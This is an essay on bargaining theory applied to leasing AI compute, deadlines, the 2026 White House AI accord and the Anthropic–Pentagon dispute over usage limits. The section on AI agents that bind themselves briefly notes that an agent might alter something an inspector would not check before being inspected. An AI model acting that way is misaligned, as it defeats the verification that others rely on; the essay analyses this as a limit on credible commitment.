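The conjecture applies only if the buyer has private information about how much it values the good and the seller has no private information. In addition, either it must be clear that even the least eager buyer values the good above the seller's cost, or buyers must respond to each new low price regardless of earlier prices. If neither of these last two conditions holds, a seller may be able to keep its price high because it expects buyers to treat one quick cut as the start of a price collapse. Wolitzky cites a proof that patient sellers can then earn almost as much as if they could commit.

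A buyer's alternatives also help the seller hold its price. If the buyer can leave for something better than nothing, the seller can charge the price it would choose if it could commit to never lowering it. Among buyers who refuse the first price but wait for a cut, the least eager would do better to leave at once, because the seller would never cut its price enough to leave that buyer with more than its alternative. The same is then true of the next least eager buyer, and so on until nobody waits. A cloud company's final price is therefore more believable to a customer that could sign elsewhere than to one that has nowhere else to go.

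*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes an experiment that supports the basic idea. One participant made all the offers, and the bargaining had no fixed end. The outcomes were close to an immediate equal split, whereas proposers who can make only one offer usually keep more for themselves.

### Two parties that might both be committed

In Coase's problem, the seller does not know how much the buyer values the good. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two parties that know what is at stake but not whether the other will ever give way. Each has some chance of being a committed type, which never gives way. A party that is not committed can pretend to be and hope the other gives in first.

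Suppose the owner and the buyer each demand 60% of the $4 billion surplus, so the owner asks for a price of $8.4 billion and the buyer offers $7.6 billion. A party that gives in gets the remaining 40%, or $1.6 billion. If each week of delay costs a party 1% of its gain, the buyer loses $16 million by waiting a week instead of accepting. If the owner gives in during that week, the buyer gains an extra $800 million. A 2% chance of that is worth $16 million, so the buyer is indifferent between waiting and accepting when the owner has a 2% chance of giving in each week.

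In general, let the parties demand shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ that add up to more than 1, and let *r*ⱼ be party *j*'s cost of delay. By waiting, *j* loses *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) per week, the cost of postponing the share that *i*'s demand leaves it. If *i* gives in, *j* receives *a*ⱼ instead of 1 − *a*ᵢ, a gain of *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. Setting the expected gain equal to the loss gives the rate at which *i* concedes:

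*λ*ᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)

*i* has to concede at exactly this rate. If *i* conceded more slowly, *j* would give in immediately. If *i* conceded faster, *j* would refuse to give in, and *i* would have no reason to keep waiting.

Abreu and Gul prove that, in their model, a party that softens its demand has in effect surrendered when both sides can make offers frequently. It has shown that it is not committed, while the other side still might be. This puts it in much the same position as Coase's seller, who cannot commit to keeping the price high.

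Since committed types never concede, each week without a concession makes a party look more committed. Let *z*ᵢ be the initial chance that *i* is committed. If *i* does not concede at the start, the chance that it is committed grows at the rate *λ*ᵢ and reaches 100% after −ln(*z*ᵢ)/*λ*ᵢ weeks. This must happen at the same time for both parties. If the owner's chance reached 100% first, a buyer that was only pretending to be committed would concede at that moment. An owner that was also pretending would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so the buyer would no longer have a reason to wait.

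The weaker party is the one that would take longer to reach certainty. To catch up, it has to give in at the very start with some probability, so that holding out becomes better evidence that it is committed. If *j* is the weaker party, that probability is

1 − *z*ⱼ / *z*ᵢ^*k*, where *k* = *λ*ⱼ/*λ*ᵢ

Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of being committed and the buyer 2%. If each concedes at a rate of 2% a week, the buyer would become certain that the owner is committed after 115 weeks without a concession, while the owner would need 196 weeks to become certain about the buyer. The buyer is therefore weaker, and it gives in at once with probability 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. If the buyer holds out instead, the owner's estimate that the buyer is committed rises from 2% to 10%, the same as the buyer's estimate for the owner.

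After that, one side or the other gives in at a combined rate of 4% a week. Half of the remaining standoffs end within about 17 weeks. The chance that the parties still have no deal after a year is about 2.5%. By week 115, only committed types are left, and they never agree.

The buyer can expect $1.6 billion whether it gives in immediately or holds out, because the chance of a better price only offsets the loss from delay. The owner can expect about $2.24 billion, more than the $1.6 billion it would get by conceding, but only because the buyer might give in at the start. After that, the owner can also expect the same amount from waiting as from conceding.

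### What scarce compute does to leverage

When compute is scarce, a buyer without chips may fall behind its competitors every week. When there is a glut, an owner with idle machines is under more pressure. The table keeps the same demands and the same chances of commitment, and changes only the cost of delay:

| Owner's cost of delay per week | Buyer's cost of delay per week | Who may give in at the start | Probability |
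|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Buyer | 96% |
| 1% | 2% | Buyer | 94% |
| 1% | 1% | Buyer | 80% |
| 1.7% | 1% | Neither | about 0% |
| 2% | 1% | Owner | 29% |
| 3% | 1% | Owner | 63% |

A reputation for firmness does not make up for a high cost of delay. The owner is five times as likely as the buyer to be committed, but it becomes the weaker side once delay costs it more than about 1.7 times what it costs the buyer. If the cost of delay doubles for both, the probabilities stay the same and the standoff lasts half as long.

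A high cost of delay has an indirect effect. When the buyer's cost doubles, the owner's chance of conceding each week has to rise from 2% to 4% to keep the buyer waiting. Each week without a concession is then stronger evidence that the owner will never concede.

A larger demand also weakens the party that makes it. Suppose both sides again lose 1% a week and the buyer insists on the even split, $8 billion. If the owner asks for $8.4 billion, the buyer gives in at the start with probability 64%, and the owner can expect to gain $2.26 billion. If the owner asks for $9 billion, it becomes the weaker side, gives in at the start with probability 29%, and can expect to gain only $2 billion. The buyer would gain little by accepting $9 billion, so waiting costs it little. The owner can therefore keep the buyer waiting with a concession rate of only 1% a week, which makes its refusals weaker evidence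 that it will not move.

As the chances of commitment on both sides shrink towards zero together, the delay disappears and the split depends only on the parties' impatience. Abreu and Gul show that, if there are enough committed types, party *i*'s share approaches *r*ⱼ/(*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ). If delay costs both parties the same, they split the surplus evenly. If it costs the buyer twice as much as the owner, the owner gets two-thirds of the surplus, a price of about $8.67 billion. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which the parties take turns making offers and neither can be committed, gives the same shares.

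How much delay hurts each party can change during negotiations. For example, a buyer might learn in three months whether its own data centre will open on time. In another model that Fanning and Wolitzky survey, the parties know when such news will arrive but not which of them it will favour. They often make aggressive demands and wait, each hoping that the other will turn out to be in more of a hurry. Proposing a compromise doesn't help, because it gives the other side a better deal to fall back on, which makes waiting more attractive to that side. A fixed end date also changes the incentives, because it limits how long either party can wait.

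### Do people bargain this way?

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two players stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed while a clock ran, and either player could give in at any moment. In some sessions, participants could not tell whether their opponent was a person or a computer that would never move from a certain demand. In control sessions, every opponent was a person.

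Participants copied the computer's demand more often when their opponent might be a computer, as the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of "complementary types", players whose demands are compatible with the stubborn player's. But many participants asked for an equal split instead of copying the computer's demand, and standoffs lasted longer than the model predicts. A company that uses the model to plan its negotiations should therefore expect more delay than it predicts.

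Field evidence also fits the model only partly. Wolitzky's review of field studies reports that strikes over union contracts seem more frequent and longer when uncertainty about private information is greater. But the two sides compromise more often than the theory predicts, and one side rarely concedes completely. Many bargainers on eBay split the difference, and even in early experiments, players made small concessions without surrendering. The model therefore seems a better guide to who has the advantage than to how the talks will end.

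### Estimating the chance that a party is committed

The result of the worked example depends heavily on how likely each side is to be committed. With equal demands and equal costs of delay, the buyer gives in at the start with probability 1 minus the ratio of its own chance of being committed to the owner's. The owner's chance is 10%, so raising the buyer's from 2% to 5% lowers that probability from 80% to 50%. If the buyer's chance is 20%, the owner is the weaker side and gives in at the start with probability 50%. In a one-off lease, probably no one could tell a 2% chance from a 20% one.

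The model also assumes that each side knows the other's estimate. As Fanning and Wolitzky acknowledge, real bargainers may not know these probabilities precisely. A record of earlier negotiations helps, and later partners can use Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon as evidence. But a company that would never give way on autonomous weapons may be flexible about price, so partners have to make a separate estimate for each limit.

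Researchers have tried to make the theory less dependent on these figures. In Shinsuke Kambe's version, neither party is committed at first, but each may become stuck with its demand after announcing it. The parties choose demands that add up to exactly the surplus and agree immediately. If the owner has a 10% chance of becoming stuck, the other party has a 2% chance, and their costs of delay are equal, the owner would get about 63% of the surplus, a price of roughly $8.5 billion.

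In 2012, Wolitzky calculated how much a party can secure without knowing what the other side believes. If its announced position has a chance *z* of binding it, it can guarantee itself 1/(1 − ln *z*) of the surplus against a rational opponent who is not committed. The owner has a 10% chance of being bound, so it can guarantee itself 30%, or $1.2 billion. To get this, it would first demand 30%, then raise its demand over time just enough to make up for the delay. This is far less than the owner could hope for in Abreu and Gul's model, but it does not require the buyer to have guessed the right probabilities.

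How long to hold out can matter less when a party has a good alternative. Suppose the buyer could rent another cluster that would leave it $1 billion ahead, and this owner insists on $9.5 billion. Giving in would leave the buyer $0.5 billion ahead, so the buyer would leave if it became convinced that the owner would never move. An owner that could move therefore has no reason to pretend it can't. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed that when both sides are in this position, they stop pretending and settle at once. The result applies mainly to greedy demands, because a party will still accept a moderate one rather than leave. In a later experiment, outside options discouraged participants from copying stubborn computer players, but the bargaining was no more efficient because participants left too often.

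A mediator can also help two parties that are both pretending. Mediators often ask each side privately whether it would accept a given price, and announce a deal only if both say yes. Fanning found that this works only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even after two acceptances. Otherwise, a party that had said yes could infer from silence that the other had refused. The party that said yes would then have reason to give in, which would reward the refusal. When the two sides are alike, mediation helps if they dislike risk or if the share each demands is larger than its chance of being committed. With demands of 60% and chances of a few percent, the second condition is easily met.

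### AI agents that can bind themselves

AI agents that negotiate for companies or governments might be able to prove that they are committed, for instance by letting others inspect their instructions. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists compute allocation among the things they could bargain over. In the model, each agent can commit in advance to restrictions on how it will bargain, and these commitments can depend on the other agent's. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise accept no less than half.

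Proof of commitment removes the doubt that drives Abreu and Gul's contest, but it may also remove the chance that either side gives in. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same, as in Schelling's problem of the crossed letters. The demands match those in the worked example, but here neither side will ever concede.

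Faster verification would not fully solve this. If each agent could see the other's commitment instantly, the first to commit would have the advantage, so both would have reason to commit before thinking carefully about what to demand. An agent could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's, but the other agent could exploit that promise by demanding more. To avoid being exploited, both might make their demands unconditional.

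The Center's preferred remedy is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how the agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In one version, the agents keep their demands but agree in advance that if they deadlock, each will propose a less damaging outcome, and they will adopt it if the proposals match. Two agents stuck at $8.4 billion and $7.6 billion might agree on a short lease of part of the cluster instead of ending all dealings. However, an agent may demand more if it expects a deadlock to be less damaging, so each side would want assurance that the fallback had not raised the other's demands. The Center also reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about such arrangements.

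DiGiovanni's model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information. It does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other or that they will reach an equilibrium, so it avoids one weakness of Abreu and Gul's model. The assumption of full credibility may be harder to satisfy. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that AI systems built with current methods could be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Before an inspection, an agent might also change something in its surroundings where the inspector would not look. A much more powerful system could act as an arbitrator, but running it might cost more than the deals are worth.

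A company today might use an AI agent to lease chips and instruct it never to pay more than $7.6 billion. Showing the other side those instructions does little to prove that the limit is firm if the company can rewrite them the same afternoon.

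## When does a deadline make a stated limit more credible?

Without a deadline, two parties that might both be committed to their limits can hold out for months. A deadline can end the standoff, and it can also make a stated limit more credible. A seller that asks for $9 billion by Friday, and says it will make no lower offer afterward, gives the buyer little time to find out whether $9 billion is really the lowest price it would accept. The buyer then also has to judge whether the seller will hold to the Friday deadline.

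### Who can move the date?

Some deadlines come from outside events, such as an export licence expiring or another tenant's lease on the same machines beginning. Neither party can move such a deadline, and once it passes the deal is gone or worth much less. For example, a tenant whose current supplier has given it 90 days' notice faces this kind of deadline when it looks for a new supplier.

In other cases, one party sets a deadline for the other to accept an offer and can extend it. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which expired on 27 February 2026, set such a deadline.

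A performance date falls after the agreement is made and is the deadline for a party to do what it promised. Missing it does not by itself end the deal. But without a deadline, a party that has done nothing can always say that it still intends to perform.

People often say that circumstances forced a deadline on them when they chose it themselves. A cloud company may say it needs an answer by Friday because another customer wants the machines on Saturday. If that customer has signed a contract, the company can show it with the price blacked out, but if the customer has only expressed interest, the company can still wait until Monday.

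### What the last offer is worth

Economists analyse a firm deadline by backward induction: they work out what the parties would do at the end, then reason back to the start. The cluster from the earlier examples is worth $10 billion to the buyer, and its owner could get $6 billion for it elsewhere. Suppose the owner must hand it to another tenant on 1 July unless the buyer signs first. The two sides take turns making one offer a week, the owner makes the last one, and each week of delay reduces both sides' gains by 1%.

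In the last week, the buyer's only alternative is nothing, so the owner can ask for just under $10 billion and take almost the whole $4 billion surplus. A week earlier it is the buyer's turn. The owner will refuse anything worth less to it than waiting, so the buyer has to offer it 99% of $4 billion and keeps $0.04 billion. The week before that, the owner has to leave the buyer only 99% of $0.04 billion. If *n* offers remain, the owner makes both the first and the last of them, and *δ* is the share of a gain that survives each week's delay, the owner's share is

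(1 + *δ*ⁿ) / (1 + *δ*)

With 51 weekly offers to go, the seller gets about 80% of the surplus, which means a price of $9.2 billion. Without a deadline, the two sides would split the surplus almost evenly. If the buyer had the last offer, the buyer would have the advantage. The party that expects to make the last offer therefore wants a close, firm deadline, while the other wants one that is distant or easy to move.

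A firm deadline makes the owner's last price credible, even without a forfeit or a rival bid, because no time is left to agree on a lower one. The owner would still rather sell for $7 billion than lose the sale, but the buyer has no chance to offer that amount. The deadline therefore does not prove that the owner's costs are high.

### Would the setter extend?

Suppose a cloud company tells a customer that its offer ends tonight, and the customer has not signed. Another day of talks would cost the company $2 million and bring a 20% chance of a deal worth $50 million to it. Extending is therefore worth 0.20 × 50 − 2 = $8 million. The company will extend unless letting the date slip would cost it more than that. In general, a self-set deadline is credible only if

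*k* > *qV* − *c*

where *k* is what the setter loses by missing its own deadline, *q* the chance that more time brings a deal, *V* the value of that deal, and *c* the cost of the extra time.

A deadline is harder to make credible if the company can extend it more than once. Suppose the company loses *k* only the first time it breaks its word, and each further day offers the same odds at the same cost. It can then keep talking until the customer signs, which on average takes five days and costs $10 million. Extending is now worth $50 million − $10 million = $40 million, so the deadline is credible only if *k* is more than $40 million.

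On the other hand, a customer that has let the deadline pass is more likely to be one that will never accept. If the chance of a deal on the next day fell to 4%, the company would gain nothing by extending the deadline and might as well stop.

The customer may also use the extra time to look for a better supplier. INSEAD Knowledge's *Delay your offer not your deadline* describes models in which two potential partners also keep looking elsewhere. An offer with a distant deadline makes the recipient choosier about rivals, because the recipient has a good offer to fall back on, but it also allows more time to find a better one. A supplier with strong competitors therefore has more reason to enforce a short deadline than one whose customer has no alternative.

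A company that sets a deadline can raise its own cost of extending it. If other customers would hear about the extension and ignore the company's next deadline, the loss could exceed $40 million. The company could also sign a contract with the next tenant that starts the morning after the deadline, so that it could not move the date.

Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, separates two threats in such an offer, to make no further concession and to leave if the other side refuses. In the model, these threats are credible because negotiators can imitate committed types, who never concede and here also leave when refused. On Friday, as with the $9 billion floor, the buyer chooses between a sure gain of $1 billion and a chance of $2 billion. It should let Friday pass unless it thinks the owner is more likely than not to leave.

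### Why deals come late

Negotiators often wait until a deadline is close, although backward induction predicts that they will sign in the first week, since both sides can see how the talks would end. In a sample of lawsuits described by Gerald Williams in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of trial. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) states that "backward induction is simply too powerful in finite-horizon bargaining." Economists have proposed several reasons for the delay.

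Negotiators do not fully control when their offers arrive. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) assumes a fixed deadline and a random delay in transmitting each offer. Each side has a reason to wait, because an offer that arrives just before the deadline leaves no time for a counter-offer, but an offer sent too late may miss the deadline. In equilibrium, the players stall at first, then make and reject offers, and agree late if they agree at all. They sometimes miss the deadline even though both wanted a deal. The expected split is close to even, far from the 80% in the example above, where the owner was certain to make the last offer.

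In a model that Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann published in the same year, a party that has refused an offer cannot later accept a worse one. A negotiator who answers to a board may well be in that position. Suppose two days remain and a coin toss each day decides who makes the offer. On the first day, the owner offers the buyer $2 billion of the $4 billion surplus. A buyer that refuses will get the full $4 billion on the last day if it wins the toss and $2 billion if it loses, because it can no longer accept less. That averages $3 billion, so the buyer refuses. It would refuse any other offer short of the whole surplus for the same reason. The owner therefore makes no serious offer on the first day, and parties that lose little by waiting settle at the deadline.

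William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2013) added a deadline to Coase's bargaining problem, in which the seller makes all the offers without knowing what the buyer would pay. As offers become more frequent, some buyers accept gradually before the deadline and a large group accepts at the deadline. The deadline also restores some of the bargaining power that the seller lost by being free to cut its price. In the earlier example with weekly offers and no deadline, the owner of the cluster can expect to gain only about $0.18 billion over its disagreement payoff. With a firm deadline ten weeks away, it could refuse to bargain seriously until the end and then ask for $8 billion, which half of the possible buyers would pay. Even after ten weeks of delay, this strategy is worth about $0.9 billion.

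Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, adds a deadline to the contest between parties that might be committed to their demands. They know the latest date on which it can fall, but not the exact day. Suppose that both demand 60% of a $4 billion surplus, that ordinary delay costs nothing, and that the deadline is equally likely to fall on any of the next 100 days. Waiting today carries a 1% risk of losing the $1.6 billion a party could get by giving in. To make waiting worthwhile, there has to be a 2% chance that the other side gives in today, which would bring an extra $0.8 billion. When ten days are left, the daily risk is 10% and the chance of a concession has to be 20%. The model therefore predicts some deals at the start, few in the middle and many near the end, as well as some failures to reach a deal.

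Fanning also finds that the deadline changes how the surplus is divided. When there is no deadline and committed types are very rare, a buyer that loses twice as much from delay as the owner gets only a third of the surplus. With an uncertain deadline, the split approaches Nash's solution however impatient each side is, which in this example means a price of $8 billion. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the contest then lasts until close to the end, when the danger of losing the deal outweighs the ordinary loss from waiting. The result requires committed types to stick to one demand. If they can change their demands over time, the split approaches the one that alternating offers would give in the same circumstances.

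This uncertainty can remain even when the exact date is public. In the *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”*, Fanning considers a known deadline and a deal that takes an unpredictable time to complete. Fanning's example is the last day for transfers in professional sports, when two teams can agree before midnight and still lose the deal because the paperwork is late. A compute lease that needs a lender's consent or an export licence carries the same risk, so the parties' real deadline for agreeing is earlier than the one in the contract.

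*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* offers a less strategic explanation. An organisation that negotiates through many people may lose track of what it has already done and even of how much time is left. A large company and several government offices could easily reach the last day this way without either side planning to.

A partner's early refusal to concede is weak evidence that its limit is real, because late deals have many causes. In all of these models, even parties that are willing to settle refuse at first.

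### Speed or breakdown

Bargainers in laboratory experiments also reach agreement late. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) compared several time-limited experiments with different designs and found that agreements were concentrated in the final seconds. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

An earlier experiment by Roth and Michael Malouf, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, shows that a deadline can pass without agreement when there is more than one plausible way to divide something. Pairs of people exchanged proposals and messages by computer to divide the chances of winning a prize. When the prize was the same for both, they always split the chances evenly. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, some pairs still agreed on equal chances, while others gave the player with the smaller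 prize a 75% chance, which equalised their expected winnings. Agreements came shortly before the deadline, and some pairs never agreed. Two companies that share a cluster could also fail to agree in time if one wants to divide it by what each paid and the other by what each needs.

A shorter deadline does not seem to make people more reasonable. In the experiment in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, first proposals and concessions were very similar whatever the time pressure. But pairs under more pressure reached agreement less often, and when they did agree, they were less likely to choose an equal split. Agreement rates fell more among pairs whose first proposals were further apart.

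In a simple model, a deadline is more likely to end in no deal when the parties' demands are further apart. Suppose that in the last minute the owner and the buyer each decide whether to give in, without seeing the other's choice. If both give in, they split the surplus evenly. If only one does, the other gets the share it demanded, and if neither does, they lose the deal. In the equilibrium where both are unsure what the other will do, each gives in with probability 80% when each demands 60% of the surplus, so the deal fails 4% of the time. When each demands 75%, each gives in half the time, and the deal fails 25% of the time. When each demands 90%, the deal fails 64% of the time. A deadline is therefore most useful when the parties are already close and could sign quickly. If they are far apart, a short extension may be worth more than the pressure.

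A party may also have a deadline that the other side does not know about. For example, a buyer's authority to spend may lapse on 30 June. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, found that negotiators did better by revealing such a deadline, though many would hide it because it looks like a weakness. The deadline ends the talks for the seller too, so a seller that knows the date has to make its concessions by then, while one that does not may plan to make them in August. *Delay costs* are different, because a buyer that loses $20 million a week by waiting bears that loss alone, and admitting it mainly gives the seller a reason to wait. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* draws the same distinction between deadlines and time costs.

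The evidence on whether this advice also holds for weak negotiators is less secure. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment in which people gained from disclosure whether their alternatives were good or bad. But Moore has since stated on Many Co-Authors, a website about who handled the data in joint papers, that Francesca Gino collected and analysed the data for the 2008 study the two published on this question. Other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. A buyer with a poor alternative also needs the seller to believe the date, and the seller has little reason to believe a claimed budget deadline until the buyer shows the board's resolution.

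### Dates for carrying out the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their frontier models and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. The accord had no dates, so nobody could say that a company was late in meeting these commitments.

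The administration and the companies set dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments. The last column shows what an outsider would need in order to check each one:

| Date | Commitment | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's members and powers |
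| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | A record of the meeting |

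Only the announcement is public by its nature. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company could miss that date without breaking its word. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all five commitments before an auditor has tested any controls.

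Meeting the December dates would reveal little about a company's intentions, because hiring an auditor is cheap for a company of this size. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company intends to build strong controls. Perhaps 95% of companies that intend to build them would hire an auditor on time, and so would 85% of those that only want the credit. If the company meets the date, the observer's estimate rises to just 53%. If it misses, the estimate falls to 25%, so the date is useful mainly for identifying companies that will not take even this easy step.

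The choice of auditor and the terms of the audit would reveal more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a firm to read its policies while another lets outside experts attack its models. Suppose 60% of sincere companies, but only 15% of the others, would let their auditor publish its findings. Seeing a company do so would raise the same observer's estimate that it is sincere from 50% to 80%. The January standards need the same scrutiny, since each company sets its own minimum and can choose one it already meets.

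A company could miss the date for an innocent reason, because all six had four weeks to hire auditors and were looking at the same time. A company that was late for this reason could name the firm it was negotiating with and give a new date, but a second delay would be harder to explain.

Whether a company makes the effort also depends on how much it would lose by missing the date. Suppose that having real standards in place by 31 January would delay a product and cost a company $30 million, while waiting until April would cost nothing. The company will be late, or write weak standards, unless it expects to lose more than $30 million by doing so. The accord imposes no such loss. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says it is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to the accord, its measures may eventually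 become law, but a law would apply to every company, including those that had met their dates, so the threat gives each one only a weak reason to be on time.

On the day the companies agreed to the dates, the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents. A company that had promised such controls and never built them could also be in a worse position, though only if prosecutors later investigated it, and the consequences would fall on that company alone.

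The administration's AI task force was also due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counted from the task force's announcement on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the dates the companies agreed to in December. Officials could use the report to name the companies that were late. If they don't, the companies will have good reason to expect that missing the next date will also have little consequence.

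## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon held to their stated limits?

The White House accord set no penalty for a missed date, but the deadline the Pentagon had given Anthropic earlier in 2026 carried a very large one. Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, would buy AI only on terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Each side had to decide how far to believe the other's stated limits.

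### A contract with the limits in it

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out both uses from the start. They allowed much else, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* reported that by February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which it reached through the data company Palantir.

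The Pentagon signed knowing about the limits. When it later called them unacceptable, Anthropic could answer that the department had worked under them for two years. The Pentagon had less evidence that Anthropic would hold to the limits. Nobody had yet pressed the company to give them up, and a supplier risks nothing by stating a limit that the customer doesn't want to cross.

The Pentagon also could not learn much from watching Anthropic enforce its stated limits. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the company could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so it depended on the military to keep its word.

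### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions.

The Pentagon could read this in two ways. In Abreu and Gul's model, a party that softens its demand shows that it is not committed, so officials had some reason to expect Anthropic to give up the last two restrictions too. But a company first gives up what it cares about least, so the restrictions Anthropic still refused to drop were probably the ones that mattered to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. A company that was bluffing to keep the contract would have had little reason to make it easier for the department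 to leave.

The Pentagon's limit became harder to doubt on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian* quotes the same memo as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints". The order let the Pentagon use Schelling's argument that a concession in one deal weakens a negotiator's position in others, because any exception for Anthropic would have invited the same request from its competitors.

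Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". These statements made retreat embarrassing, so both sides' limits became more believable but compromise became harder. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, kept exchanging polite emails and draft clauses, but any clause they agreed on would now be judged against their own sides' public statements.

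### What each side argued

Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. The department offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing and invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. It would not go further because it had to prepare for what China might do with AI and because, in Michael's view, a private company should not set the military's rules. He said the military would be responsible if it used the technology unlawfully.

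Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, made a related argument. He said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations.

Two incidents made such a veto seem more plausible to officials. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but the Pentagon pictured officers phoning a supplier during an operation. Then an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's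 *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael named no step the company had taken to stop it. Still, officials had reason to worry that Anthropic might one day interpret a limit more broadly than they did.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of a person's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not cover the use that worried him most. He denied wanting a say in operations and wrote that military decisions belonged to the department.

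On the night of 25 February, the Pentagon sent new wording that press reports called its best and final offer. Anthropic replied that the wording made almost no progress and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The concern was reasonable for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can change its own policies, and a clause that merely acknowledges a policy gives a supplier little protection if that policy changes.

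The Pentagon's refusal to accept a clause ruling out the two uses was weak evidence that it intended either one. Suppose Anthropic saw a 10% chance that officials wanted room for mass surveillance. Officials who did would refuse the clause perhaps 90% of the time, and officials who only wanted to keep suppliers out of military decisions perhaps 80%. The refusal would then raise Anthropic's estimate from 10% to about 11%. The Pentagon had the same trouble interpreting Anthropic's motives, since a company that wanted power over the military and one that distrusted future governments would both have insisted on the clause.

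### Two threats and one deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

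In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. The threats imply claims about Claude that are hard to reconcile, although a military can depend on a product it does not trust. The government could still coherently make both threats, since it could carry out whichever suited it.

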